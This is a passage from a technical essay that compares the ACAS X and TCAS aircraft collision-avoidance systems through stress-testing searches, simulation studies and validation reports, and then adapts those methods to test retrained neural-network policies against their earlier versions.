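The turning-only path has a probability density of 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹, between 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the fast vertical closure and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the fast climb. These are densities, so 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ doesn't mean that one encounter in 3,700 follows that path. The likelihood that the search maximizes also leaves out how probable the starting situation is. This matters for the turning-only path, because Lee and colleagues doubt that aircraft would normally reach its starting positions. They judged all 28 paths to be rare in real operations, including the fast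 climb. The fast climb could be rare despite its higher density if the aircraft was already climbing steeply at the start, because the density doesn't include the probability of starting that way.

### Why ACAS X waits

ACAS X alerts late by design. Holland and colleagues plotted when each system alerts if two level aircraft approach head-on. TCAS alerts about 26 seconds before they pass if they are within 600 feet of each other in altitude. ACAS X alerts in a much smaller region and almost always later. At a separation of 500 feet, it issues no RA, whereas TCAS always issues one. Aircraft flying under visual rules often pass airliners at 500 feet, and such passes accounted for 51 percent of the TCAS alerts recorded around busy American airports. In simulations of those encounters, ACAS X issued 67 percent fewer alerts than TCAS.

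Waiting also gives a system more information. Holland and colleagues show an encounter in which one aircraft descends while another climbs towards it and then levels off. TCAS tells the descending crew to continue down through the other aircraft's altitude, then to climb, and then to level off. ACAS X waits slightly longer and issues a single RA to level off, which the crew already intended to do.

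A later version of ACAS Xa kept this characteristic. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, compared it with TCAS 7.1 on radar recordings covering 12 million flight hours in Europe. ACAS Xa issued 638 RAs, against 1,624 for TCAS. But it issued a corrective RA in only 85 percent of very close encounters, against 97 percent for TCAS. The missing RAs were all in encounters where the aircraft converged very slowly. The standards groups accepted this in exchange for fewer alerts, since the simulations showed no substantial increase in collision risk.

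The plots by Holland and colleagues cover level aircraft, for which waiting does little harm. A second of delay leaves less time to widen the vertical gap but doesn't reduce it. In the fast vertical closure, each second of delay reduces the gap by 140 feet. Lee and colleagues therefore present late alerting as a trade-off between handling rare steep encounters and avoiding nuisance alerts in ordinary ones. Their search can supply examples of the steep encounters, but it doesn't estimate how often those encounters or nuisance alerts occur.

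### Four failures of TCAS

In the reverse search, TCAS was the system that failed:

| Encounter | NMAC at | Probability density | TCAS | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, then reversal | 41 s | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² | Told the aircraft to cross in altitude, then reversed just before they did | Issued early preventive RAs and kept them apart |
| Double horizontal crossing | 50 s | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Cleared its RAs after the first crossing and alerted again too late | Kept a vertical gap with "do not descend" |
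| Triple altitude crossing | 40 s | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Alerted as the aircraft crossed in altitude, then reversed | Issued crossing RAs slightly earlier and kept them |
| Vertical chase | 43 s | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ | Told the aircraft to cross again just after they had crossed, then reversed | Issued an early "do not descend", then a climb |

Three of the four include a reversal that came too late to help. Suppose two aircraft are following RAs towards each other's altitude, each at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A reversal takes effect after three seconds, during which they close by 150 feet. They close by nearly 80 feet more as they level off at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If they are less than about 230 feet apart in altitude when the reversal comes, they will cross anyway. Each pilot then follows an instruction that made sense before the crossing, and the aircraft move back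 towards each other.

This happens in the encounter with a crossing and then a reversal. The aircraft approach at right angles and converge vertically. Lee and colleagues think the original RAs might have worked if TCAS had kept them. They also blame those RAs for coming late, which left TCAS with a difficult choice of direction, and suggest that the encounter is near a boundary where a small change in the data alters that choice.

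In the triple altitude crossing, the aircraft approach almost head-on at nearly the same altitude. TCAS issues its first RAs just as they cross, so by the time the pilots respond, each has to fly through the other's altitude. TCAS reverses the RAs, but the aircraft cross again during the pilots' three-second response delay. When the pilots follow the reversal, the aircraft cross a third time and have an NMAC. The vertical chase ends similarly. Both aircraft are descending at different rates, and they have already crossed and begun to move apart when TCAS tells them to cross again.

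Tracking errors probably contributed as well, because both systems estimate the other aircraft's vertical rate from altitude reports that come in steps of 25 feet. If an aircraft starts to climb at 5 feet per second, its reported altitude may not change for up to five seconds and then jump by 25 feet in one second, which looks like a much steeper climb. Both systems smooth out such jumps with a filter, which predicts the next report and corrects its estimate by part of the error. TCAS uses an alpha-beta filter, in which the size of the correction is fixed, so smoothing the jumps more makes it slower to register a real manoeuvre. ACAS X uses a modified Kalman filter, which adjusts the correction according to how uncertain the estimate is and tracks with less error and less lag.

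In the triple altitude crossing, aircraft 2 changes its vertical rate at 17 seconds, just before the first RAs. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may be why ACAS X alerted earlier than TCAS and chose a better direction. They didn't test this. Giving TCAS the true vertical rates, for instance, would show whether its failure comes from the filter or from the rules.

Turns cause errors in the estimated time to closest approach. Suppose two aircraft are 16,000 feet apart and closing at 400 feet per second, so that they would meet in 40 seconds. If a turn doubles the closing speed, they will meet in 20 seconds, and a system that would have alerted 26 seconds before closest approach has already missed that moment. The vertical chase includes a change of heading just before the first RAs. In the double horizontal crossing, TCAS predicted a safe pass and issued mild limits on the vertical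 rate, then cleared them once the aircraft had passed each other. Both aircraft kept turning, aircraft 2 more tightly than before, and they met a second time. The NMAC came in the 50th second, the last one that the simulator runs, so a slightly slower version of the encounter would have counted as a success for TCAS.

ACAS X alerted earlier than TCAS in three of these four encounters. A differential search tends to return cases in which the failing system acted later, whichever system that is, because it rewards encounters that the other system handled in time. The search results are therefore not enough to conclude that ACAS X generally alerts later. The plots by Holland and colleagues are better evidence for that, since they compare the two systems over a range of situations, not only where one failed.

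One vertical chase in which ACAS X does better than TCAS is not enough to conclude that it handles vertical chases better in general. EUROCONTROL found that the later ACAS Xa had a higher risk ratio than TCAS, 0.46 percent against 0.36 percent, between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had the system and the other aircraft didn't broadcast satellite positions. The risk ratio was higher because ACAS Xa induced NMACs in vertical chases.

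### Comparing 28 failures with 39

Lee and colleagues write that the search found 39.3 percent more NMACs with TCAS than with ACAS X, and they call it reassuring that random sampling also favours ACAS X. The percentage comes from comparing 39 failing paths for TCAS with 28 for ACAS X, counting each path as a separate finding. But the ten paths from a starting situation come from the same search tree, so many of them may be variations on one failure. ACAS X had 2.8 failing paths per failing situation, and TCAS had 1.8. One more failing situation for ACAS X could have added up to ten paths, raising its total to 38, against 39 for TCAS.

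The starting situations are a better unit of comparison, because each one gets its own search. TCAS failed in 22 of them and ACAS X in 10. If both searches were equally likely to succeed, each of the 32 failing situations would be equally likely to belong to either system, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would occur about 5 percent of the time. If the paths were independent, the same calculation for their split of 39 to 28 would give about 22 percent. The situations are therefore better evidence of a real difference than the published percentage, but they are not conclusive.

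The calculation also assumes that the situations in one search are unrelated to those in the other. Lee and colleagues don't say whether both searches used the same 2,700 situations. If they did, a tester should leave out any situation that produced a failure in both directions, because it doesn't show which system is worse. If there were five such situations, the comparison would be 17 against 5, and a split that uneven happens by chance less than 2 percent of the time. Publishing the list of situations would show which calculation applies.

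It is also unclear how many of the paths are new-only or old-only failures. Lee and colleagues describe checking the ten best paths for an NMAC, but they don't mention checking that the other system avoided one. The outcome terms of a double failure add up to zero, so a double failure with ordinary manoeuvres could be among the ten best paths if the search found nothing better. All seven published encounters show real differences between the systems, but a tester who repeats the experiment should report the four outcomes separately.

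Each count is the number of situations in which a search found at least one failure within 3,000 attempts, not a failure rate. The searches found new-only failures of ACAS X in 10 of 2,700 situations, or 0.37 percent, which is about 21 times the NMAC rate of ACAS X in random encounters from the same encounter model. New-only failures can't be more common than all failures, so 0.37 percent can't be the rate at which they occur. The share would rise with more attempts and change with a different reward. If a search found no NMAC, the situation may be safe, or the search may have missed the failure.

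Because the counts don't weight failures by how often they would occur, they can't show which system's failures are more dangerous. The most probable of the published ACAS X failures, the fast climb, has a density about 32,000 times that of the most probable TCAS failure, the vertical chase. If the densities could be compared directly, that one ACAS X failure would be more probable than all four TCAS failures combined. But densities depend on units and on how many times the pilots changed their rates, so the comparison is rough. A better way to compare the risks is to continue each encounter with fresh random numbers from just before the systems diverge, then weight the result by how often that starting situation arises.

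### The search on ACAS X alone

In their earlier search on ACAS X without a baseline, Lee and colleagues found an NMAC in 18 of 100 starting situations, about 49 times the share in the differential search. The earlier search tested version 0.8.5, without the penalty for pilots who accelerate against an RA, and its reward guided it towards near misses from the start, so this ratio does not show how often TCAS fails in encounters in which ACAS X fails.

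Two differences have the opposite effect. The differential search made 3,000 attempts per situation instead of 2,000, and it kept ten paths instead of one. The share of situations in which a search finds a failure depends heavily on such choices. When three aircraft started on a circle and headed for its centre, a search on version 0.8.5 found an NMAC in 25 of 100 situations after only 1,000 attempts each.

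The failures of ACAS X version 0.8.5 suggest that the two systems share some weaknesses. In one failure, the aircraft cross in altitude before a pilot has responded to the first RA. The pilot then starts to climb from below the other aircraft, a reversal comes too late, and the encounter ends in an NMAC at 36 seconds. TCAS fails in nearly the same way in the triple altitude crossing. Both systems can give only vertical instructions and depend on pilots who respond seconds later, so changing the logic can make this kind of failure rarer but can't easily remove it.

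A tester could measure how many failures the two systems share by running search-then-replay on version 0.10.3, with the penalty for disobedient pilots and the same 2,700 starting situations. The fraction of NMACs in which TCAS also fails would show how much of the drop from 18 percent to 0.37 percent comes from the baseline, and how much from the newer version and the changed search.

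## From the cases found to the decision to replace

Regulators deciding whether ACAS X should replace TCAS have to weigh a few unusual encounters against averages over very large numbers of simulated ones. The averages favour ACAS X. Lee and colleagues report that, on three sets of encounters, the NMAC probability is 17 to 54 percent lower with ACAS X than with TCAS, and ACAS X issues 52 percent fewer alerts. On the set from the Lincoln Laboratory model, there are about 218 NMACs per million encounters with TCAS and about 174 with ACAS X.

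### What the averages leave open

These two rates determine only the difference between old-only and new-only failures, which is about 44 per million encounters. New-only failures could occur at any rate from 0 to 174 per million, with the old-only rate about 44 higher. The table gives three possibilities, and its last column shows how many times more common new-only failures would have to become, with everything else unchanged, to cancel the advantage of ACAS X.

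| New-only, per million | Old-only, per million | Both fail, per million | Factor that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 170 | 12 |
| 50 | 94 | 124 | 1.9 |
| 170 | 214 | 4 | 1.3 |

With 4 new-only failures per million, ACAS X would still be safer even if the encounter model were badly wrong. With 170, the advantage would disappear if the model understated how often the relevant encounters occur by about a quarter. Encounter models have had such errors. EUROCONTROL writes that the previous European model did not adequately cover encounters like the one at Überlingen. Traffic also changes after the data are collected. Controllers at Maastricht now see aircraft descending as slowly as Mach 0.65, where they used to expect at least Mach 0.75.

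Paired runs would measure the new-only rate. The tester simulates random encounters with ACAS X, reruns every NMAC with TCAS and matched random numbers, and counts the new-only cases, in which TCAS succeeds. In Stroeve's *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), 50,000 ACAS Xa encounters took 20 minutes on an eight-core PC. At that speed, ten million encounters would take just under three days and produce about 1,740 NMACs to rerun. If a tenth of these were new-only, the tester would know the new-only rate to within about 15 percent.

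A search can't measure how often the new system fails where the old one succeeds, because the number of failures it finds is not a failure rate. The published ACAS X failures prove only that this rate is above zero. A search is useful for finding failures too rare to turn up in ten million random encounters. Such failures barely affect the average failure rate unless real traffic produces them far more often than the encounter model does.

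### Judging a single case

To decide how much a found case should count, a tester can work through four questions:

1. Could real aircraft get into the starting situation?
2. How often would it lead to an NMAC with each system?
3. What would prevent the failure?
4. What would that remedy cost in other encounters?

In the most probable of the published ACAS X failures, one aircraft climbs at more than 80 feet per second towards another in level flight, and ACAS X alerts too late.

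In the starting situation, an aircraft climbs at 80 feet per second, or 4,800 feet per minute. The climbing aircraft in Stroeve's simulations climb at 1,200 to 2,500 feet per minute. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, recommends lower vertical rates for aircraft about to level off near other traffic, and European validation criteria use 1,500 feet per minute as the limit. So the situation is unusual but possible. A tester can check whether it occurs by looking for similar climbs in radar recordings. EUROCONTROL extracted about 1.6 million encounters from its recordings, so a situation that arises in one encounter in 100,000 should appear there about 16 times.

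Suppose that one encounter in 100,000 starts this way, and that when the tester reruns it many times with fresh random numbers, 3 percent of runs end in an NMAC with ACAS X and 0.5 percent with TCAS. The fast climb then adds 0.25 NMACs per million encounters, while ACAS X prevents 44 per million on average. To cancel that gain, the fast climb would have to make up about one encounter in 570. The percentages are invented, but a tester could measure them in an afternoon, and the estimate of 0.25 would have to be too low by a factor of more than 100 to change the decision.

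At 80 feet per second, the aircraft climbs 400 feet during the pilot's five-second delay and another 400 feet while levelling off. At 1,500 feet per minute, it climbs only about 165 feet in total. Limiting climb rates near level traffic would therefore prevent most such failures without changing ACAS X. Faster responses would also help. Some Airbus aircraft have autopilots that follow RAs automatically. If this cut the delay from five seconds to two, it would have the same effect as issuing the RA three seconds earlier.

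An earlier RA would cause the most trouble when a climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another one. Such level-offs are the main source of unwanted RAs in Europe, and ACAS Xa issued 86 percent fewer RAs than TCAS in the most common type. Fifteen seconds before closest approach, the aircraft in the fast climb is 1,200 feet below the other and climbing at 80 feet per second. A crew that had climbed equally fast but was braking at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity to level off 1,000 feet below would still be climbing at 57 feet per second at that height. ACAS X would have to distinguish these speeds using altitude reports in steps of 25 feet. Most crews start to level off sooner and do it more gently, which makes their level-offs easier to recognise.

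Alerting earlier only for very fast climbs might therefore add few RAs, but the developers would have to run the changed logic on ordinary traffic to find out. On these assumptions, the fast climb justifies trying a narrow change to the logic but not keeping TCAS.

### How much depends on the simulator

Lee and colleagues simulated perfect sensors and pilots who always obey. Stroeve's study dropped both assumptions. It simulated 50,000 encounters of each of four types, all at about 12,000 feet, and ran each encounter 20 times with random errors in the measured altitude, distance and bearing. Without any system, the aircraft in one group of encounters would have an NMAC, and those in the other would pass 110 to 500 feet apart vertically, so the system induces any NMAC in the second group. The table gives NMACs per million runs.

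| Flight paths | Both pilots respond: TCAS | ACAS Xa | One pilot ignores RAs: TCAS | ACAS Xa | Induced: TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1 | 0 | 4,780 | 2,240 | 0 | 0 |
| Turns | 2,080 | 47 | 10,600 | 10,300 | 168 | 10 |
| Changes of vertical rate | 1,800 | 1,600 | 21,300 | 15,300 | 85 | 122 |
| Turns and changes of vertical rate | 3,930 | 3,430 | 33,300 | 39,800 | 338 | 485 |

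Sensor errors reduce the advantage of ACAS Xa over TCAS. When the flight paths include both turns and changes of vertical rate, ACAS Xa has 38 percent fewer NMACs than TCAS with perfect sensors, but only 13 percent fewer with realistic errors. With changes of vertical rate alone, the advantage falls from 32 percent to 11 percent. Most of the added risk comes from a constant error in each aircraft's altimeter. A comparison with noise-free sensors, like the one by Lee and colleagues, therefore probably overstates the advantage of ACAS X in the kind of encounter where failures are most common.

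How pilots respond to RAs affects the number of NMACs far more than the sensors or logic do. In the most complex encounters, replacing TCAS with ACAS Xa prevents 500 NMACs per million when both pilots respond. If one pilot ignores the RAs, there are about 29,000 more per million with TCAS and 36,000 more with ACAS Xa. Stroeve cites an analysis of American radar data in which pilots responded to only 62 percent of RAs to climb or descend. In a European analysis of 1,176 RAs, 10 percent of crews had not responded or had moved the wrong way after eight seconds, and another 31 percent had responded too weakly.

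ACAS Xa does worse than TCAS in two parts of the table. If one pilot ignores the RAs and the flight paths include both turns and changes of vertical rate, 3.98 percent of runs end in an NMAC with ACAS Xa and 3.33 percent with TCAS. ACAS Xa also induces more NMACs whenever vertical rates change, with 485 per million in the complex encounters against 338 for TCAS. Combining the two groups of encounters into one total requires knowing how often aircraft would pass 300 feet apart and how often they would collide.

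ACAS Xa's disadvantage with an unresponsive pilot seems to contradict EUROCONTROL, which found a 47 percent lower risk with ACAS Xa when one pilot ignores the RAs. The mix of encounters could account for much of the difference. Stroeve drew speeds and manoeuvres evenly from fixed ranges, and notes that straight paths are far more common in real traffic than turns combined with level-offs. On straight paths, ACAS Xa halves the risk compared with TCAS. In a mix of only straight encounters and the most complex type, TCAS would be safer overall only if the complex type made up more than about 28 percent. EUROCONTROL also tested a later version of ACAS Xa than Stroeve, who used a development version and left out satellite positions.

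The tuning of ACAS Xa may also explain why adding altimeter errors after each run, instead of simulating them throughout, understates its risk more than that of TCAS. The designers adjusted the system's costs over many rounds of simulation, and Stroeve suggests that this may have fitted it too closely to the simulator. Stroeve did not test this, but the possibility is a good reason to compare the two systems in a simulator that the designers did not use for tuning.

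These simulations also assume that pilots are equally likely to obey both systems. EUROCONTROL points out that frequent false alerts may lead pilots to ignore RAs, so a system with half as many alerts could gain in a way that the comparison misses. Validation studies usually combine the results for obedient and disobedient pilots like this:

P(NMAC) = R × P(both respond) + (1 − R) × P(one ignores)

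R is the probability that the pilot responds. At R = 0.9, the most complex encounters result in about 6,870 NMACs per million with TCAS and 7,070 with ACAS Xa. If fewer false alerts raised R to 0.91 for ACAS Xa alone, its rate would drop to 6,700, and it would be the safer system in these encounters. Nobody knows yet whether fewer false alerts will have this effect, and a search with a fixed pilot model can't test this.

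### From findings to approval

Lee and colleagues worked as part of the ACAS X validation team and reported their results to the developers, who could use them to improve the logic and assess its risk. According to Katz and colleagues, the developers also had evidence from 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests, and from a later nine-month evaluation in which ordinary airline pilots flew with ACAS Xa across the United States. The evaluation led to changes in the traffic alerts and the tracking software. RTCA accepted the standard in September 2018.

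The first manufacturers to build the system found further problems. *ED-256 Ch. 1*, a revision of the standard by EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, corrected them and added changes that the European and American regulators had asked for.

EUROCONTROL's validation of a later version is the clearest published example of the decision to replace a system. The validation had two conditions for allowing ACAS Xa into European airspace, no degradation on average and no observed area of serious degradation. Analysts ran both systems on the same encounters and looked for any measure on which ACAS Xa was significantly worse. They simulated about 140 million combinations of encounter and equipment, which took three months on cloud computers. When pilots followed their RAs, the overall risk was 16 percent lower with ACAS Xa, or 24 percent lower if the other aircraft broadcast satellite positions.

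ACAS Xa still missed some of the criteria that a European research programme had set as essential in 2015. Its rate of corrective RAs in very close encounters was 85 percent, below the required 95 percent. EUROCONTROL traced the extra risk of ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet to RAs that tell an aircraft in a vertical chase to level off on the far side of the other aircraft's altitude.

EUROCONTROL still recommended acceptance. It treated the criteria as a guide because they dated from the development phase. It also argued that the loss in that altitude band was about a tenth of the overall gain, and small compared with the risk from pilots who ignore their resolution advisories (RAs). In the same band, ACAS Xa did better than TCAS when one pilot ignored the RAs.

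This reasoning is sound for a choice between two systems, since keeping TCAS everywhere would mean more collisions overall. The vertical chases are still worth fixing, and EUROCONTROL also recommended looking for a change that would fix them without losing the other benefits. The need is greatest during the transition, because when an aircraft with ACAS Xa meets one with TCAS that doesn't broadcast its satellite position, the weakness in this band can make the pair less safe overall than two aircraft with TCAS.

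### ACAS X in 2026

Regulators have moved in stages toward allowing ACAS Xa to replace TCAS. The FAA published its technical standard for ACAS Xa equipment in February 2020 and stopped taking new applications for TCAS approvals two years later. In 2023 EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed rule changes affecting the European regulation on collision avoidance systems.

By early 2026, both regulators had acted to permit ACAS X, but not to require it. In October 2025, Katz and colleagues described TCAS as the currently mandated system. The United States requires it on turbine aircraft with more than 30 seats or a take-off weight above 15,000 kilograms. Katz and colleagues expect TCAS to stay in service well after ACAS X arrives, which is why both systems use the same method to agree on which aircraft climbs and which descends.

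The January 2025 collision near Washington involved a regional jet and an Army helicopter. American investigators later recommended a mandate for ACAS X. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended, and they see the accident as an argument for ACAS Xr, a version of ACAS X designed for helicopters.

Operational use will test the parts of the system that simulation covered least. EUROCONTROL simulated the advisory logic over the equivalent of about thirty billion flight hours, but developers had tested the tracking software on only tens of thousands of hours of data, often from flight trials. Despite careful validation, two recent tracking faults in TCAS equipment took more than 12 months to find and correct.

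Both systems broadcast a message whenever they issue an RA, so researchers can collect real alerts from the ground and compare them with the simulations. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring ACAS Xa throughout its service life. It also asked for crews to be warned in training material that some very close encounters will produce no RA and that an RA may come without a timely traffic alert before it.

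## Testing a retrained policy against its predecessor

Airlines flew with TCAS for about thirty years before regulators let ACAS X replace it. Developers of a neural network that drives a car or controls a walking robot may replace it with a retrained version whenever they have new data. Such a network, called a policy, turns observations into actions, and retraining adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Lee and colleagues suggested using DAST to check such updates too, but they tried it only on ACAS X and TCAS.

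### Why retraining breaks what worked

A neural network uses the same weights for every input, so correcting its output in one situation also changes its output in others. An engineer who edits one rule of TCAS, by contrast, can at least list the rules that stay the same.

Take a controller with only two weights:

braking = w₁ × closing speed + w₂ × rain

The rain input is 1 on a wet road and 0 on a dry one. Suppose the car brakes too weakly in the rain at a closing speed of 2. A standard training step moves each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on closing speed, w₁, rises by 2 small units and the weight on rain, w₂, rises by 1. Braking on the wet road then rises by 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 units. On a dry road at a closing speed of 3, it rises by 3 × 2 = 6 units, which is more than in the wet situation used for training. Large networks behave in much the same way for a small training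 step. Training on one input changes the output at another unless the contributions of the individual weights happen to cancel.

Retraining can change a policy's behavior even without new data. Training usually starts from random weights and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data produce different networks, which can have the same average score but fail on different inputs. A new reward can also change which action is best. If developers raise the penalty for late deliveries, a delivery robot may pass closer to pedestrians, even on routes where it was never late.

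Training a policy to correct its mistakes can also change its behavior where it already performed well. *AeroRSI* (2026) describes a drone policy that improves by training on corrected versions of its own poor actions. If it trains only on these corrections, it picks up habits from them, such as frequent turns, and drifts in situations that needed no correction. To prevent this, the developers add states from successful flights to the training data, with the current policy's own actions as the targets, and replay the previous round's corrections. This limits drift in the states they sampled but constrains the policy less elsewhere.

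### Negative flips

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input. When the old classifier labels an input correctly and the new one doesn't, researchers call this new-only failure a negative flip. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when the new model has to distinguish more classes. An input's margin is its distance from the boundary where the model would change its answer. Extra classes tend to shrink the margins of the old ones, so a slight shift in a boundary can flip an answer that the old model gave with confidence.

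The usual measure is the negative flip rate, the probability that the new model is wrong given that the old one was right. As with NMAC rates, the two models' averages don't determine it. If the old model is right on 90 percent of inputs and the new one on 92 percent, the rate could be 3 percent, meaning 2.7 percent of all inputs got worse, or 8 percent, meaning 7.2 percent did. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried to predict which of a language model's correct answers would become wrong after an update, using signals available when the model answers. No signal worked everywhere, so testers still have to run both versions.

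The code around a network can cause flips too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) kept the weights of V-JEPA 2 fixed and compared versions of the code that feeds it videos, testing whether the model could tell physically possible scenes from impossible ones. Fixing a fault in how the code padded its inputs changed accuracy by 0.2 points, but results got worse on 5 of the 506 tests and better on 6.

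For controllers, *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) counts all four combinations of success and failure for 14 robot policies on 8,000 pairs of episodes each. The robot attempts each task once in an unchanged world and once with an event that alters the world partway through. The policy stays the same, so this doesn't measure retraining, but it shows how much a change in the average success rate can leave out. SmolVLA had the smallest drop in its success rate, 11.0 points, but lost the largest share of its original successes, 56.1 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for MolmoAct2. SmolVLA had completed only 26.1 percent of the episodes in the unchanged world, so about 14.6 percent of all pairs went from success to failure and 3.6 percent went the other way.

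Yousefizadeh and colleagues compared InterFuser, a neural network that drives a simulated car using cameras and lidar, with a version they retrained on extra data from its developers' own pipeline. Of the 2,573 test cases they collected from all their searches, 1,967 showed a difference in how badly the two versions broke an expected rule. They searched for differences in either direction, so this isn't a rate of regressions.

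### What changes from the ACAS X case

ACAS X and TCAS choose from the same short list of advisories, so a tester can find the first second at which they disagree. Two versions of a neural policy, however, disagree at almost every step, usually without consequences. For example, the old one might steer 2.0 degrees to the left and the new one 2.1. Counting differing actions would flag every episode, so the test should compare only outcomes.

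Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, measure how much the choice of action in each state affects safety. For each action, they compute the highest probability of staying safe that is still achievable after taking it, then rank the states by the gap between the best and worst actions. The gap is zero on an open road where every action leaves a 99.9 percent chance of staying safe, and 59 points at a junction where one action leaves 99 percent and another leaves 40. They use the ranking to choose where to test a single policy, but a tester could also use it to choose which disagreements between two versions to examine. The method needs a model of the environment with a finite number of states, which a driving simulator doesn't provide.

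Without such a model, a tester can swap the policies partway through an encounter. The old policy controls the car up to some moment, the new one takes over, and the disturbances stay the same. If the car crashes when the new policy takes over at second 12 but not at second 13, the new policy's actions between those two times were decisive.

The search is also harder because the two versions are similar. If retraining began from the old weights, the new policy has probably inherited most of the old one's weaknesses, and a search on the new policy alone will mostly find failures that both share. In a joint search, the two policies' miss distances are nearly equal, so the outcome terms of the printed DAST reward almost cancel. Capping the baseline's miss distance restores some guidance towards danger, so it is more important here than it was for ACAS X.

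A success by the old policy is also weaker evidence than a success by TCAS, whose faults engineers had studied for decades. The old policy may have been in use for only a few weeks, after tests on situations much like its training data. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that methods for testing such policies commonly generate test cases using the policy under test. Tests generated with the old policy target its faults, so passing them is little evidence that the new policy has no faults of its own. A tester should rerun those tests and also run a new search for failures of the new policy.

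### One pair of runs proves little

In the ACAS X study, only the pilots' manoeuvres were random, and the seeds fixed them. But many learned policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that the network sets, and some simulators vary between runs even with a fixed seed. The same policy can then fail on one run and succeed on the next from the same starting situation. The tester therefore needs to estimate each policy's probability of failure over repeated runs and compare the two.

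Suppose a tester tries 1,000 starting situations, and in every one of them each policy fails 10 percent of the time, so retraining has changed nothing. With one run of each policy per situation, the new policy will fail and the old one succeed in about 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 90 of them. The tester can remove these flukes in two rounds, using fresh random numbers each time:

1. Run the new policy 10 more times in each of the 90 situations, and keep those in which it fails at least twice. About 24 remain.
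2. Run both policies 100 times in each of the 24, and keep those in which the new policy's failure rate is at least 10 points higher. When there is no real difference, only about 1 percent pass, so probably none remain.

A real regression would usually pass both rounds. If the new policy fails 30 percent of the time and the old one 10 percent, the case has an 85 percent chance of passing the first round and about a 97 percent chance of passing the second. The two rounds take 5,700 runs, compared with 18,000 for running both policies 100 times in all 90 situations. The original pair of runs can't count towards the totals, because the tester picked the case based on their results.

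Comparing policies on rare failures takes many more runs. Distinguishing a 0.2 percent failure rate from a 0.1 percent rate takes about 12,000 runs of each policy, so here too, starting the reruns partway through the encounter saves computation.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues used a simulator whose results varied between runs, and each test took about two minutes. They ran each test once, ran it twice more if it broke the rule by more than a set amount, and kept the median of the three results. This removes many flukes, but three runs are too few to tell the rest from real differences. If a violation occurs in 10 percent of runs and appears in the first, it will also appear in the median 19 percent of the time. For a violation that occurs in 30 percent of runs, the figure is 51 percent.

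### A procedure for two versions

There appears to be no published study that applies DAST to two versions of a retrained neural policy. The parts exist, however, and a tester could combine them like this:

1. **Inputs.** Freeze both versions, including the code that prepares observations and carries out actions. Fix the simulator, the probability model for the disturbances, the starting situations, the definition of failure, and the margin by which the old policy has to succeed.
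2. **Coupling.** Start two copies of the simulator in the same situation with shared seeds. Give each source of disturbance its own random numbers, and give the policies' own random choices separate ones. Run the old policy against itself first, to check that the copies agree.
3. **Reward.** Use the differential reward with a capped baseline, a large enough bonus for a new-only failure, and a penalty for unlikely disturbances.
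4. **Search.** Look for new-only failures, then swap the two policies and spend the same computing time on old-only failures. Also search the new policy alone, to find failures that both versions share.
5. **Confirmation.** Rerun every case with fresh random numbers, as in the example above, and keep those with a clear difference in failure probability.
6. **Sorting.** Group the confirmed cases by cause before anyone tries to fix them.

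In step 4, the adversary should choose the disturbances but not the policies' random choices. Otherwise it will find runs in which the new policy happened to pick a bad action and the old one a good one. If enough runs are available, the program can score each sequence of disturbances by its average result over several runs.

The search on ACAS X and TCAS took 8,100 processor-hours, which is a lot of computation to repeat after every retraining. Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation*, reuse earlier searches. In one experiment, they saved ten versions of a policy during a million training steps and trained an adversary against each in turn. The adversary combines what earlier adversaries learned with a new part that learns from scratch, and another network sets how much weight each gets in each situation. This can reduce the training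 the adversary needs. Continuing to train the previous adversary often gave worse results than starting over. Their search rewards any failure of the current version, whether or not earlier versions share it.

Choosing better starting situations also saves time. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that a well-trained agent's own reward gives a search little guidance. In a pole-balancing task, for example, every successful test earns the same reward. They therefore start with the hardest versions of the task, such as a pole that is already moving fast, and spread the remaining tests evenly. This more than halved the testing effort compared with random tests. The even spread is needed because an agent can pass a hard test and fail an easier one.

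Step 6 can use the method of Yousefizadeh and colleagues almost unchanged. They fitted decision trees to the test cases, turned the branches into if-then rules, and kept at most 30 rules that best predicted the difference between the versions. One rule covered scenes with steadily moving vehicles on the left and static obstacles ahead or to the right. It applied to 5.74 percent of the differences, and in those scenes the retrained version did moderately better. With the reward in step 3, a tester would get separate rules for regressions and improvements.

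Rules like these describe where the new policy fails but not why. To narrow down the reason, a tester can run the new weights with the old surrounding code, or train again on the same data with a different random seed. If the second network handles the case, the seed probably mattered more than the new data or reward. The tester can also shift the starting situation slightly and run again. Lin and colleagues found that some failures fill whole regions of starting situations and others are isolated points. Regions deserve attention first, since real encounters are more likely to fall inside them.

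Existing studies cover parts of this procedure. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* lets the adversary disturb a neural controller's camera images, but it tests only one system. Yousefizadeh and colleagues compare two versions, but instead of using a likelihood model, they penalize scenarios that differ too much from about 800 scenes recorded in earlier simulated drives.

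### Delta, a challenger trained on test data

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Test*, compare a trained agent with a second agent that learns from the first one's test records. Their tool, Delta, works in two phases:

- In the safety phase, an existing tool called CureFuzz makes small changes to the starting state and looks for failures such as a fall. Delta records every episode.
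- In the optimality phase, Delta trains the second agent, the challenger, on these recordings without any new simulation. It then varies the starting state again, runs both agents, and reports an issue whenever

R(challenger) > R(agent) + δ

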